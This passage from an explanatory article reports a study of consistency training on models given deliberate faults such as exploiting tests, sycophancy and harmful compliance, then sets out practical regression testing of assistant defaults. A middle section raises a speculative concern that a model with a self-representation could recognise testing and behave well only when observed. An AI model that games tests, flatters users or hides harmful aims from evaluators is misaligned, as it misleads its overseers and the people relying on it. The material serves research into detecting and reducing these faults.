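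The researchers then applied seven methods they class as consistency training and measured how often the fault appeared before and after. Two of the methods pair a plain prompt with a version that adds a misleading cue. For example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the other version adds that the user thinks it is 14. One method trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have similar internal activity for both.

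| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Average change when matching answers | Average change when matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting tests | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broadly harmful answers | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on an irrelevant word | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that the methods tend to remove faults that vary and strengthen consistent ones. Models that exploited tests did so in many ways, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise.

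In control experiments, models trained on their own most likely answers, without comparing or selecting any, still exploited tests less in 70% of runs. Much of that improvement may therefore come from retraining a model on its own output. The same training didn't increase sycophancy, so selecting among answers seems to contribute to that problem. But sycophancy also rose when a separate model selected answers by quality, so the problem isn't unique to selecting for consistency.

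The increase in sycophancy also depended heavily on the starting model. The methods raised it by an average of 19.8 points in a base Llama model, which had only learned to predict text, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work by Irpan and colleagues found that matching answers or internal activity reduces sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the answers being copied, because an ordinary model's answer to the plain prompt is usually sound, while their faulty models often showed the fault there too.

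The researchers created the faults on purpose, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. They advise correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before training for consistency, and running safety tests again afterwards. A separate test supports rerunning the safety tests, because the models' average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after the training.

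This study did not measure coding defaults, but the security tests described earlier suggest what might happen. Rewarding agreement across sessions would probably remove the weak login code that Codex wrote in only one of its Python sessions. But the code from every session lacked a limit on password guesses, so the same reward would leave that fault in place and might make it harder to train away later.

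### Whether consistency encourages a model of itself

Training a model to be consistent in nearly everything it does raises a more speculative concern. Pres and colleagues discuss the possibility that the easiest way for a model to satisfy so many demands is to form a compact representation of itself, including what it tends to do and how people treat it. A model can behave consistently without such a representation, but having one becomes more useful as the demands grow broader and stronger.

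A model with this representation could more easily recognise when it is being trained or tested. If it also had harmful aims, it could behave well when observed and differently elsewhere. Simple consistency tests might miss this, because it would behave the same way in every test.

Pres and colleagues don't consider the concern decisive. They expect models that describe their own behaviour accurately to be easier to oversee, and think deception becomes harder to sustain as consistency checks cover more situations. They still think it is essential to test models for deception and for awareness of being tested.

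Their reply depends on the descriptions being accurate. The paper says that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty, and that plausible explanations easily persuade people. The concern applies much less to narrow training. Training a model to use universal time in every booking system is unlikely to make it represent itself, but training it to match its behaviour to its self-descriptions across many subjects might.

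### What companies can do without retraining

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can still control part of the variation if it *pins* the version, which means requesting an exact release instead of the newest one. This prevents a sudden change of defaults when a new model arrives. The pinned model can still make different choices from one session to the next, or when a request is worded differently. The provider may also change the software that runs the model. When the provider eventually retires the release, the company faces all the changes since that release at once.

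Where the service allows it, the company can lower the temperature. This usually makes repeated runs more alike, though it can favour a less common choice or make an assistant ask fewer questions, as the first section showed. It does little to reduce the differences caused by rewording a request. On TriviaQA, a model at temperature zero had 77.8% agreement across phrasings before training. Even when every phrasing came with the same documents, agreement was only 88.5%.

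The lowest temperature may not be the best setting for keeping answers stable when a request is reworded, either. De Mijolla and colleagues found the most similar answers at temperature zero. But *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* tested a small Qwen model on long explanations and found agreement of 35.3% at zero, 37.7% at 0.5 and 34.0% at 1. These differences are small, so a company should test a few settings on its own requests.

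Irrelevant text can also change a choice, even when the model version and temperature stay fixed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added material such as random character strings to questions for models including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Individual answers changed in ways that overall accuracy did not show, and longer additions generally made the problem worse. An assistant's prompt often contains old messages and search results, so the same request from two users may come with very different surrounding text.

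*Regression tests* check whether existing behavior still works after a change. Developers normally use them for features, but they can also test defaults. A team would list the choices that matter, such as the time format or whether the photo tool keeps the originals, and run a set of requests to record how often the current model makes each choice. It would then repeat those requests before adopting a new version, prompt or setting.

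A test of a default has to allow for chance. If the assistant uses universal time in 90% of sessions, a test that passes only if all ten runs use it will fail 65% of the time even though nothing has changed. If the test instead fails only when fewer than seven runs use universal time, false alarms drop to about 1%. That test would detect a fall to 50% about 83% of the time, but a fall to 70% only about 35% of the time. Detecting smaller changes takes more runs. A team that used this ten-run test on 50 such defaults would get at least one false alarm in nearly half of its test rounds.

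The tests should include several wordings and some realistic surrounding text, and record each choice as well as whether the program works. When a test finds a change, the team has to decide whether the new choice is better. If it isn't, the team can specify the old choice in the assistant's instructions or keep using the old version of the assistant for as long as the provider offers it.
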